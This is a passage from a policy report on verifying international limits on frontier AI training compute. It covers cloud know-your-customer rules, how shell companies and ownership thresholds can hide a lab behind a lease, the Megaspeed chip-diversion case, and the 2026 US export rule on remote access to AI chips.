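The US draft contained a version of pooling. Providers could join a consortium that used privacy-preserving methods to detect cyberattacks, and Commerce would count membership in a provider's favor if it applied for an exemption from the identity checks. Membership was voluntary, and adding up a lab's training compute would have been a new task for a consortium meant to find hackers. Exempt providers would still have had to report large training runs by foreigners.

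### Providers outside the scheme

L can also choose a provider that has no duty to report. The US draft applied to American providers and, through them, to foreign resellers of their services. It excluded American providers' foreign subsidiaries, as several companies had requested. If the operator in H were a subsidiary instead of a branch and sold its own capacity, neither it nor R would have to report L's run.

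Many providers that rent chips to Chinese companies would be outside the US draft too. The draft wouldn't have required Indosat, an Indonesian company, or Datasection, a Japanese one, to identify INF Tech or Tencent unless it was reselling an American provider's capacity. American firms made the chips, but selling hardware to a data center doesn't make a company a cloud provider.

Egan and Heim want the United States to persuade other countries to adopt matching rules, starting with those that host many data centers. Their model is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has issued 40 recommendations that members put into national law, and it publishes a list of countries with inadequate safeguards. Banks then apply stricter checks to customers from those countries. With a similar body for compute, a lease in an uncooperative country could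 itself be a warning sign. As a last resort, Egan and Heim propose that the United States threaten to withhold AI chips from countries and companies that don't comply.

A country that adopts these rules alone may lose business. Companies warned Commerce that foreign customers might leave American cloud providers, and Egan and Heim accept that customers who value privacy might move to countries with looser rules. The country with the strictest rules would then have the least information. Shared rules reduce this risk, but they can be expensive. Financial institutions spent an estimated $274 billion worldwide on financial crime compliance in 2022. Rules for compute should cost far less because they would cover at most a few thousand large leases, rather than hundreds of millions of bank accounts.

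### Chips that the user owns

If S buys chips and installs them in a rented building in H, there is no cloud provider to report the training run. The landlord supplies space and electricity, which don't count as IaaS under the US draft. In the draft's example of a company that trains a model on equipment in someone else's building, the company has to report the run, and the landlord doesn't.

Heim and colleagues propose counting such a company as its own provider. This closes the gap in the rules but leaves L's group to report on itself. An honest company would file a report that is useful to the other members, but a company that had set up S to hide a run would not file one.

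The rules could also cover businesses that deal with S but don't belong to L. A chip seller knows how many chips it delivered and where, and a landlord knows how much power the tenant uses. Egan and Heim leave open the possibility of including hardware suppliers and in-house computing, though they think the US government would probably need new legal authority to do so. Sellers would have to disclose their order books, and banks or drug companies with large private clusters would have to register even if they never trained a frontier model. The resulting list would show who had enough chips for a frontier run but not what they did with them. Members could still compare it with E's declaration and ask about any missing chips.

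### A provider that helps the user

KYC rules rely on the provider being willing to obey them. R might know about L's plan and falsely report that S is running a chatbot. It could have a strong commercial motive, since a run of L's size would bring in tens of millions of dollars. The operator could be complicit too, especially if it belonged to a government that wanted E as an ally.

American banking shows that a rule achieves little without enforcement. According to Egan and Heim, regulators didn't enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985, but customers also became more evasive. Egan and Heim would therefore combine serious penalties with rewards for whistleblowers and spot checks on companies.

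If only R is dishonest, the operator's records can expose it, because they would show 32,500 chips running for three months while R's report described a modest chatbot service. Under the US draft, Commerce could also ask for an audit of the operator's identification program. If the operator lies too, the regulator needs information from someone else, such as an employee, the chip seller or the electricity company. Inspectors might then have to enter the data center, where they could also see information about customers with no connection to L. The project could limit this exposure by using independent auditors and letting them report only on leases above the threshold.

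### Who receives the report

The US proposal was aimed at foreigners. Its identity rules would have exempted any account whose customer and beneficial owners were all American, and its training reports would have covered only work by or for foreign persons. So if the United States joined a project and promised to limit its labs, an American lab could train on an American cloud without anyone filing a report. Heim and colleagues would include domestic customers whose use passes the frontier threshold, so that the government could see risks at home.

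The remote-access rule of November 2026 also serves American export policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the rule's purpose as preventing companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule's license requirement for remote access depends on whether the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. If neither E nor its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places, L's lease doesn't trigger that requirement.

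Under a pledge, reports about E's labs and agencies need to reach both E and the other members. E needs them because it has the power to stop L. But if only E received them and it secretly supported the run, it could ignore them or warn L to hide the run better. The operator should therefore send the same report to E and the project's shared body at the same time. The report should name the actual user as well as S, and give the site, the dates, the number of chips and the compute used so far.

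Privacy law in H or the terms of the contract may forbid the operator to send this information abroad. Even if H never joins the project, E could address part of the problem by legally forbidding L and its subsidiaries to rent large amounts of compute unless the contract allows the provider to report to the project. A lease without that clause would then break E's law as soon as L or S signed it, before any training began.

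## Can ownership checks see through shell companies?

A provider's report helps the other members only if it connects the contract to L. The contract is in S's name, though, and most of the records R can check come from S. Ownership checks will expose a careless front company, but they work badly against a user who has planned for them, because most of them count shares and L can run S without owning many. They work much better when the checker also asks who pays, who does the work and who gets the model.

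### How a user's name drops off the contract

A *shell company* has no real staff or premises and does little except hold assets or sign contracts. Suppose L wants S to be one. A law firm registers S in a third country and supplies a *nominee director*, a local resident who signs what L's lawyers send and may do the same for hundreds of other companies. A *nominee shareholder* holds S's shares and promises, in a private agreement, to vote as L wishes and transfer the shares on request. L may also get a power of attorney, which lets one of its managers act for S without holding a formal position there.

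A chain of holdings makes ownership harder to trace. The nominee might hold S through a company in a second country, which belongs to a company in a third, with a trust at the top. Every register in the chain can be accurate and still list only the next owner. R would have to ask in each country, and one country that keeps ownership secret is enough to stop the search. L can also replace an owner in the chain after R has finished checking.

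The certificate of incorporation, director's passport and bank letter that R obtains are all genuine, but none of them shows whose instructions the director follows.

### Three tests on one structure

Nominees defeat a check by hiding a stake that would otherwise count. L can also stay under the thresholds without hiding anything. Suppose that S has these shareholders:

- L, with 20%;
- a holding company, A, with 40% (L owns 45% of A, and three unconnected investors own 20%, 20% and 15%);
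- an investment fund of E's government, with 10%;
- three of S's managers, with 10% each.

L's founder owns 30% of L. L lends S $80 million of the $87 million S needs for rent, and can demand the money back at any time. Of S's 40 engineers, 34 are on leave from L. A contract gives L the only copy of the finished model.

| Test | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does any individual own 25% of S? | L's stake is 20% + (45% × 40%) = 38%. The founder's share of that is 30% × 38% = 11.4%. Nobody else has more than 10%. | Pass |
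| Do L and E's public bodies together own 50%? | 38% + 10% = 48% | Pass |
| Does L control S, counting contracts, financing and staff? | L provides 92% of the rent and 85% of the engineers, and receives the model. | Fail |

The 25% threshold passes over L because, like the one in the American cloud proposal, it counts only individuals.

American sanctions practice applies the 50% rule at each link in the ownership chain instead of multiplying percentages down it. If restricted parties own at least half of a company, that company becomes restricted too, and its whole stake in the next company counts. L owns only 45% of A, so A's 40% doesn't count and the total is 30%. If L's stake in A rose to 50%, the total would jump to 70%. Multiplication would give exactly 50%, which is also enough to fail. L therefore has a reason to keep its stake in A at 45%.

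Although the other shareholders could outvote L at every meeting, L could still stop the job by calling in its loan and taking back its engineers. S could then neither pay R nor run the job.

A control test can flag innocent companies. A bank that lends a start-up most of the money for its rent would meet the financing criterion, and a university that lends it researchers might meet the staffing one. If one criterion is met, R should therefore ask questions. If two are met, R should presume that S acts for L unless S shows otherwise. R is in a good position to demand the loan agreement, the staff list and any contract about the model, because S wants the chips and R can refuse to supply them.

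### Do the firms that set up companies ask who is behind them?

Providers and banks both rely on ownership checks that someone else should have made when the company was formed. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested those checks in *Global Shell Games*, a field experiment they first reported in 2012 and expanded into a book in 2014. They posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company confidentially, and sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 corporate service providers in 182 countries. These firms, often law or accounting practices, register companies for clients. Under international standards, they should establish who the real owner is, normally from certified identity documents.

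The researchers randomly varied the emails so that they could attribute differences in the replies to differences in the requests. Some customers came from rich countries with little corruption, while others came from countries with a reputation for corruption or had a background that suggested terrorist financing. Some emails mentioned the international rules or the penalties for breaking them, and some offered extra money for skipping the paperwork.

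In 48% of their replies, the firms didn't ask for proper identification, and in 22% they asked for no identity documents at all. Many emails got no answer, which may have been a way of refusing. Telling firms about the rules did not make them more careful, even when penalties were mentioned, and offering them a premium made them less careful. They also responded surprisingly little to obvious signs of risk.

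Surprisingly, providers in tax havens such as Jersey and the Cayman Islands followed the standard more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain, and so did providers in developing countries. This is probably because rich countries had spent years pressing the havens to regulate these firms while leaving many of their own unregulated. So a provider would be making a mistake if it relaxed its checks because S came from a respectable country.

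L needs only one careless firm. If each reply independently has a 22% chance of asking for nothing, ten replies give L a 92% chance of finding one. A cloud company deciding on an $87 million contract has more reason to be careful than a firm selling a company for a small fee, so these rates don't apply to cloud providers. But the papers that S shows the cloud company may come from a firm that sells companies this way.

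The standard became stricter in March 2022, when the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) amended its recommendation on company ownership. Countries should now keep beneficial-owner information in a public authority's register or have an equally efficient alternative. In its *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (2022), the FATF found that 52% of the countries it had assessed had the necessary laws on company ownership, but that only 9% were applying them effectively.

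A register is also unreliable if its entries aren't checked. Britain opened a public register in 2016, and two years later the campaign group Global Witness found that it listed about 4,000 beneficial owners under the age of two. Britain began to require identity verification in November 2025. Elsewhere, access and coverage have shrunk. The European Union's top court struck down general public access to member states' registers in November 2022, and in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners to its new register. An AI project should use registers to find contradictions but not treat an entry as proof.

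### Megaspeed

The most prominent case of unclear ownership in the AI chip trade is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that US officials suspect of diverting chips to China. It began as the overseas arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud computing company with ties to state-backed investors, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. 7Road registered it in Singapore in 2015. In March 2023, five months after Washington first restricted advanced AI chips, the company changed its name to Megaspeed and its ownership passed to Huang Le Limited. Thairath Online describes Huang Le Limited as a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Megaspeed's founder, Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang.

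Ownership moved again in November 2023, to a Singapore company called Swiftdata that was weeks old. Thairath Online calls Swiftdata a shell company and names Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean, as its owner. Liang (2026) reported in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* that Singapore's records list him as the sole director of both companies. The Straits Times found an interior design firm when it visited Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026.

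On paper, Alice Huang's role as managing director of Megaspeed ended in November 2023. But when American agents inspected the company in June 2025, they interviewed her as its chief executive, according to a joint statement by the Justice and Commerce Departments (Department of Justice, 2026). Megaspeed says she left on 30 August 2025. For about 19 months before the inspection, the company's list of officers therefore omitted the person investigators treated as its head.

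This doesn't prove that she owned Megaspeed or that its director is a nominee, since a chief executive can work for someone else. But it shows what a share-based check would have missed. A 25% test would have identified a Singaporean businessman, and a 50% rule would have found no blacklisted owner. A control test would have led to the executives. Most of them were based in China, according to a letter from Senator Cotton's office that relied on press reports.

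American officials also suspected Alice Huang of spying for China. If a state agency was directing her, Megaspeed could have been a proxy for a government as well as a supplier to companies. No public finding establishes that an agency was directing her, and Singapore's home affairs ministry denied investigating her over such links.

The size of the business is much clearer. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) cites company filings showing that Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, while its revenue rose from zero to $294 million. The filings list only two officers. Customs records from Malaysia and Indonesia show imports of at least $4.6 billion in Nvidia hardware from 2023 to November 2025, or about 136,000 chips, more than half of them Blackwells. Bloomberg called Megaspeed the largest buyer of Nvidia chips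 in Southeast Asia.

The location of some of the chips is disputed. According to a Bloomberg report quoted by Epoch AI, Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI converts the gap of 50,000 into about 111,000 H100-equivalents, enough for three runs of L's size at once. Some of the missing chips may have been in transit or in storage, and Senator Cotton's letter mentions controlled chips that American officials found still in their boxes at a Malaysian data center. Crypto News Navigator reports that Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwells, but this can't describe the same count if more than half of the 136,000 chips were Blackwells, because the 86,000 would then have included at least 18,000 of them.

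Megaspeed's customers included large Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot, and Crypto News Navigator names Alibaba as one. Renting to them was generally legal at the time. Alibaba may also have helped finance Megaspeed. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix, one of Megaspeed's Malaysian companies, allegedly to buy Nvidia servers. If so, Alibaba was both a lender and a customer, which a control test would detect but a share register would not.

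The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean police carried out the on-site check. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its police are separately investigating suspected breaches of Singaporean law.

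On 23 November 2026 Commerce added Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Apex and four Megaspeed subsidiaries to the Entity List. Exporters now need a license to supply them, which Commerce will normally refuse. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubted that the listing could block AI chip sales at all, because it lacked the usual footnote on foreign-made products with American technology. Commerce replied that its rules on advanced chips already cover those sales.

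Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the listing is based on a "significant risk" of diversion, not on a finding that any took place. Bot Mutiny had found no report of criminal charges by 24 November. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says that it cooperated with the inspections and has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Alibaba denies that Apex diverted restricted chips. The purchases, changes of ownership and investigations are well established, but the alleged smuggling and the identity of whoever ultimately controlled Megaspeed are not.

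### The American rule on affiliates

Commerce had to name seven companies because the Entity List normally applies only to the companies on it. A listed firm could often keep buying through an existing or new subsidiary. On 30 September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security published an interim rule that extended the restrictions to foreign companies in which listed parties own at least half, directly or through other companies.

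If that rule had been in force in November 2026, listing Swiftdata alone should have covered Megaspeed and its four subsidiaries, assuming Megaspeed held at least half of each. It would not have covered Apex, whose link to the group was financial. The rule also would not cover Aivres, the server maker that reportedly supplied many of Megaspeed's chips, because the blacklisted Inspur owns only a third of Aivres's parent.

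The rule lasted about six weeks. According to Tan, China responded to it, and to American tariffs, with sweeping export restrictions on rare earths. The two governments then agreed to a one-year truce, and the Bureau suspended the rule from 10 November 2025. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged it to 10 January 2027. At the same time, China extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 American entities by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

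As of December 2026, the affiliates rule remains in the regulations but has no effect. It will apply again after 10 January unless the Bureau acts. The remote-access rule of November 2026 doesn't depend on the affiliates rule, because it is based on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered.

An AI project should expect similar bargaining. Ownership rules affect many companies at once, so they are valuable concessions in talks about other issues. If E's duty to count affiliates were only in its own regulations, E could suspend it in return for a trade deal, whereas suspending a treaty duty would require the other members' consent.

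### Why compute is easier to check than money

L would have trouble hiding a run that needs 32,500 chips for three months, even though it can hide its name. A money launderer, by contrast, can split a sum into thousands of transfers and send them through dozens of banks in an afternoon.

Few companies sell these chips. Nvidia alone could tell investigators much of what Megaspeed had bought, and Senator Cotton's letter puts Megaspeed's purchases at nearly 2% of Nvidia's worldwide data center sales in a year. A buyer that large stands out even if nobody knows who owns it. But one seller's refusal is not enough. Crypto News Navigator reports that another batch of Blackwells reached Megaspeed in the autumn of 2025, months after Nvidia had put it on the "no sell" list. The chips could have come from earlier orders or from another supplier, so server makers and resellers should also be told when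 a seller refuses a buyer.

The contracts are also large enough to justify expensive checks. A bank can't spend $50,000 investigating each new account, but that is less than 0.06% of the price of an $87 million lease. It would pay for interviews with S's managers, a review of its loans and payroll, and searches in every country in the chain. If the owner still wasn't clear, R could refuse the lease, so an obscure structure would count against S. Under a simple 25% test, S would pass if no owner was found.

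Inspectors can count chips at the site where they are installed, and landlords can act even when the chips' ownership is unresolved. Bridge Data Centres, owned by the investment firm Bain Capital, replaced Megaspeed with another tenant at its Malaysian site, according to a memo to lenders reported in Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026). The memo gave no reason. However, a site visit does not identify a remote customer, so inspectors would still need the contracts and log-in records.

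These advantages help little if the authorities act slowly. About 17 months passed between the on-site check at Megaspeed and its blacklisting, long enough for five 90-day runs. A project therefore needs to establish who owns S before the lease begins. If doubts arise later, the operator should be able to pause the job, keep the partly trained model and give S a few days to produce its loan agreements and staff records.

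## What happened when the United States regulated remote access?

Since 19 November 2026, American export rules have required suppliers of AI chips to get a license if they know that a data center, in any country, will use the chips to provide a large amount of computing power to companies from China or certain other countries. This is the fullest attempt so far to base a rule on who uses the chips, but it is imposed by the country that supplies them rather than by the user's own state. Unlike E, which has power over L but not over the data center in H, the United States has power over that data center's next order of chips but not over a lab in Shanghai.

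### Why renting chips was not exporting them

American export law covers things that cross a border or change hands, such as chips, software and technical plans. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that its rules didn't cover selling computing capacity over a network, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Bureau reached the same conclusion about software on an American server, as long as foreign users couldn't download it or obtain its code.

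Meanwhile the rules on buying chips became stricter. Since November 2023, suppliers have needed a license to sell advanced chips to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The Bureau confirmed in May 2026 that this also applies to those companies' foreign subsidiaries, as the law firm Crowell's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could still rent 10,000 H100s from another company in Malaysia without the license required to buy even one.

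In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to control the whole market with the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, treated groups of countries differently, and restricted exports of some closed models' weights. Biden officials reportedly consulted the incoming Trump team about it, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). But industry and several American allies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce the rule. It promised a replacement but hadn't decided what would be in it. For the next 18 months, as Morrison Foerster note, companies couldn't be sure which parts of the old rule still applied.

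In January 2026 Commerce included a condition on remote users in a rule on chip sales to China itself. Under the terms in the Federal Register (2026), a license requires the Chinese buyer to run strict know-your-customer checks to prevent unauthorized parties from using the chips over a network. Stanciuc reported that by August the Bureau was mapping how Chinese firms legally rented Nvidia chips abroad, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the practice.

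### A bill to regulate the service itself

Congress could solve the problem by giving the Bureau power over remote access itself. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, would do this. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, the Act would let the Bureau regulate foreigners' use of controlled items "through internet or cloud services".

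Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* reports that the Senate version, S. 3519, has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors. The bill needs the Senate's approval and the President's signature. Wiley's account of the law when the November rule took effect still starts from the 2009 opinion, so the bill had apparently not become law by then. If the Senate doesn't act before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

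A power this broad raises a dispute over which cloud services it should cover. The phrase "internet or cloud services" literally covers infrastructure, platforms and finished software. Even someone in Beijing who types a question into an American chatbot is using controlled chips over a network. Requiring a license for all such access would cut Chinese users off from ordinary software and reverse the Bureau's old position on hosted programs. Covering only infrastructure would avoid that, but a lab could then train on a managed platform where the provider supplies the scheduling tools. Covering every platform would force providers to check huge numbers of customers who only host websites or databases.

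It would be better to base the test on who decides what the chips compute than on the product's label. That test would cover a customer that runs its own training code on a managed platform, but not one that only sends questions to a finished model. The bill would give the Bureau the power to regulate remote access and leave it to draw this line in later rules, so the dispute would probably continue after the bill passed.

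### What the November rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its rule under its existing power over chips, without waiting for the bill. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to export chips, re-export them or transfer them within a foreign country for a prohibited use. In export law, a change in who uses an item or what it is used for can count as a transfer, even if the chip stays in its rack. The Bureau can therefore regulate a data center's use of its chips without declaring that cloud access is an export. Wiley concludes that the 2009 position survives in a much narrower form.

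Suppose E were one of the countries on the American list. R wants to buy chips for its site in H and rent them to S.

The seller must first consider who the user is. The rule covers an entity if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a listed country. S is registered elsewhere, but L is its parent, so the rule covers S. The rule also covers indirect access and compute provided "to or for" such an entity. If a law firm owns S on paper and S runs L's job, the compute is still for L. The Bureau expects sellers and data centers to look into direct and indirect ownership and control, which goes beyond counting shares. The word "entity" should also include a ministry or a public university, although the rule's summary mentions only companies.

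However, a company can move its headquarters. If L's founders moved the parent company to Singapore and left the engineers in E, the result of the test would depend on what officials accept as a headquarters.

The duty applies when the supplier has "knowledge" of the prohibited use. As in the 2024 cloud proposal, this includes deliberately avoiding the facts, so a supplier should ask questions if an order is for far more chips than R's known customers need. A supplier that asks reasonable questions and receives convincing lies probably lacks knowledge, so the rule is much more effective against careless sellers than against well-built front companies.

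R can't avoid the rule by buying from a non-American manufacturer that uses the same chips. The United States claims authority over foreign-made chips that depend on its technology, and it kept that claim worldwide when it repealed the Diffusion Rule. Export law normally doesn't cover foreign products with only a small share of American content. According to Morrison Foerster, that exception doesn't apply here, so a covered chip inside a foreign server remains subject to the rule if someone in the supply chain knows of the prohibited use.

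The rule still applies after the sale. If R buys chips for a hospital and two years later wants to rent them to S, the owner or operator of the data center must first get a license, even if it had no part in the original purchase. Otherwise, R could name a harmless customer when ordering the chips and switch to S once they arrived.

Data centers that already served Chinese customers when the Bureau published the rule have 90 days to get a license, until 17 February 2027. That is just long enough for a 90-day training run that began on the day the rule took effect. Data centers that continue without a license will "face future export restrictions". This threat matters much less to an operator that is content with its current chips than to one that wants the next generation. Officials will decide license applications case by case, so some existing leases may continue.

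Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows each user, need no license. The Bureau exempts them because, in its view, they don't pose the same threat to national security. But companies train recommender systems on the same chips as language models, and a firm like ByteDance could legitimately need thousands of those chips. A data center that relied on the exemption would have to know what its customer was computing, and it couldn't establish that from the lease.

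A second part of the rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is. The Bureau considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. The text of the data center rule covers data centers "wherever located", though some press accounts apply it only to these five countries. Commerce can add countries to the list, and it threatens import restrictions and other penalties against governments that tolerate evasion.

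### How much compute fits under the threshold

The data center rule applies above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip speed in US export rules. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it processes. For an H100 on 16-bit numbers, without the sparsity shortcut, that gives

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

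A data center can therefore provide 758 H100s to Chinese customers without a license. At 40% of peak speed, these chips would perform 758 × 3.08 × 10^21 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days.

One such cluster would need more than ten years to reach the 10^26 FLOP in E's pledge, but it could do the computation DeepSeek reported for its V3 model in about five months. It would pass the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty in 39 days.

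The newer B200 performs about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 40,000 and the limit is 300 chips. The total compute allowed is the same because a faster chip uses proportionally more of the allowance. The B300 differs because a chip that handles several number formats counts at its highest TPP. Nvidia advertises about 15 × 10^15 operations a second for it on 4-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 60,000, although it is no faster than a B200 on 16-bit numbers. The table assumes 16-bit training at 40% of peak speed.

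| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips allowed without a license | FLOP in 90 days | Clusters needed for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 758 | 2.3 × 10^24 | 43 |
| B200 | 40,000 | 300 | 2.3 × 10^24 | 43 |
| B300 | 60,000 | 200 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 65 |

The threshold is low enough to cover all the large Chinese leases known from press reports. INF Tech's 2,304 chips in Jakarta are almost eight times the threshold, Tencent's reported 5,000 in Osaka are about 17 times, and ByteDance's planned 36,000 in Malaysia are 120 times.

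A lab could try to rent 43 separate clusters and use them together. The rule addresses this by counting "linked data centers" together, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. If one operator divides 32,500 H100s among 43 buildings and connects them, the rule applies to the total, so the operator needs a license.

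If the lab instead rents from 43 unrelated operators and connects the clusters with its own software, the sites might meet the definition, because they would be sharing one workload. But each operator would see 758 busy chips and some internet traffic. It would probably not know about the other 42 operators, and without that knowledge it would not need a license.

Such a run would be slow because a large model's updates have to travel between distant sites. Generating synthetic data or sample answers for reinforcement learning avoids this problem, since each cluster can run its own copy of the model and send back only text. In the example of L's four-part run, such work could account for much of the third and fourth jobs, or close to half the total compute.

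The threshold also seems to apply to the data center, not the user. Ten Chinese start-ups that each rented 100 H100s at the same site would together exceed it, though none of them could train a frontier model, while one lab with 750 H100s at each of 43 unlinked sites would stay within it. Morrison Foerster already advises operators with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest. It also recommends that companies consider submitting comments on the threshold and on how the Bureau adds sites together.

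### Chips that never leave the United States

The rule covers exports, re-exports and transfers abroad, so it does not apply to a chip that Nvidia sells to a data center in Virginia. A Chinese lab can rent that chip much as before, subject to the older limits on sanctioned customers and on military and weapons uses. Chinese companies already rent compute in American data centers, and ChinaTalk's estimate of their total use includes a figure for these rentals.

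This result is odd for a rule meant to keep American computing power from Chinese labs, but it follows from the 2009 opinion. The Bureau could regulate data centers abroad through the chips they had imported, but for chips in the United States it would have to regulate the service. The Remote Access Security Act would fill this gap. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* says the bill would bring some foreign use of chips in the United States under export control, and predicts that it would require more know-your-customer checks. Commerce proposed in 2024 to collect reports on foreigners' large training runs in the United States, but the proposal never took effect.

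The gap is less dangerous than it looks because the US government can supervise American cloud companies more easily than resellers in third countries. It can subpoena the American companies' records and talk to their staff. But it needs a reason to investigate, and no rule requires a provider to report that a Chinese customer has begun a training run.

### How sellers, prices and Beijing reacted

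Nvidia had started limiting its customers before the government did. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in early November the company told cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) describes the limit as a refusal to sell to customers that rent more than half their chips to Chinese firms. Because one version counts revenue and the other counts chips, a cloud company could meet one limit and exceed the other if its Chinese customers pay unusually high or low prices.

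Neither version caps the amount of compute. A provider with 30,000 B200s could have rented almost 15,000 of them to a single Chinese lab, enough for 10^26 FLOP in under three months.

After the rule, some sellers went much further than the law required. CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported on 26 November that these sellers would no longer supply neoclouds that rented any of the resulting capacity to Chinese companies. Under the law, a Chinese university could still rent 50 chips. The sellers' caution makes sense, because they can't know how a data center will divide its capacity in two years, and refusing these customers costs less than monitoring them.

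Chips intended for Chinese tenants soon came onto the market. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) cites a CNBC report that sellers were offering thousands of B300s. Jack Duhamel, president of the marketplace GPU Mart, attributed the surge directly to the rule, and one seller had told his company the same. Nvidia has also reportedly stopped shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries.

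Rental prices also fell. The start-up Liquid Compute put the price of a B300 at $7.72 an hour at the end of October and $7.19 on 24 November, a drop of 7% (Stan, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*, 2026). Liquid Compute's chief executive, Ronit Jain, said that Asian neoclouds with Chinese customers had spare capacity and were trying to sell it to American customers.

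The evidence that the rule caused the fall in price is thin. It comes from one index, run by a company that is building an exchange for computing capacity, and the period began before either Nvidia's limits or the rule. The price was still 58% higher than a year earlier, and new B300 orders took 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, which doesn't suggest an oversupply of chips.

If the spare capacity is real, it helps users whom the rule doesn't cover. L's run would take about 12,900 B300s for 90 days. That would cost $200 million at the late November price, about $15 million less than at the end of October. Unless E is on the American list, L could take over a lease that a Chinese company had to give up. The rule could therefore make it slightly cheaper to breach E's pledge.

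The price of the same hardware rose in China. Before the rule, a B300 machine cost $2.8 million on the black market (Downing, 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*). Afterwards, sellers asked up to $3.4 million for a server, five to six times the American price (Ferreira, 2026, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*). The two figures may not describe identical equipment, but lower rents outside China and higher prices inside it are what one would expect if the rule had begun to separate the two markets.

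Smuggling is a poor substitute for renting at these prices. A B300 server usually holds eight chips, so a lab would need about 1,600 servers for a run of L's size. It could pay up to $5.5 billion for them, 27 times the price of the lease, though it would keep the chips afterwards.

On 17 November, the day after the Bureau released the rule, China's commerce ministry asked for talks and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026). The ministry argued that the curbs went against agreements between the two countries' leaders and endangered the global chip supply. Xi Jinping was about to host Donald Trump at a summit in Shenzhen, and the two countries' trade truce was due to end in January. The threat is worth taking seriously because Washington had suspended its affiliates rule a year earlier after Beijing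 restricted rare earth exports.

### The case against the rule

Cloud companies outside the United States object that they will lose customers. One reaction to Nvidia's limits in early November, before the rule made matters worse for these companies, was "It will definitely hurt business." Nvidia is less worried. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive at the time, said on 17 November that she expected strong results because demand far exceeded supply. That is a good answer for Nvidia, but it doesn't help an operator that borrowed money to build a data center for one Chinese tenant and now has to replace that tenant.

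Such an operator can also complain that the government changed the rules after it had made the deal. The 2009 opinion had allowed the business, and lawyers had called INF Tech's lease in Jakarta legal. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable". The 90-day period and the case-by-case review reduce the harm to operators if the Bureau approves some applications. If it refuses them all, operators will have had three months' notice to end contracts that run for years.

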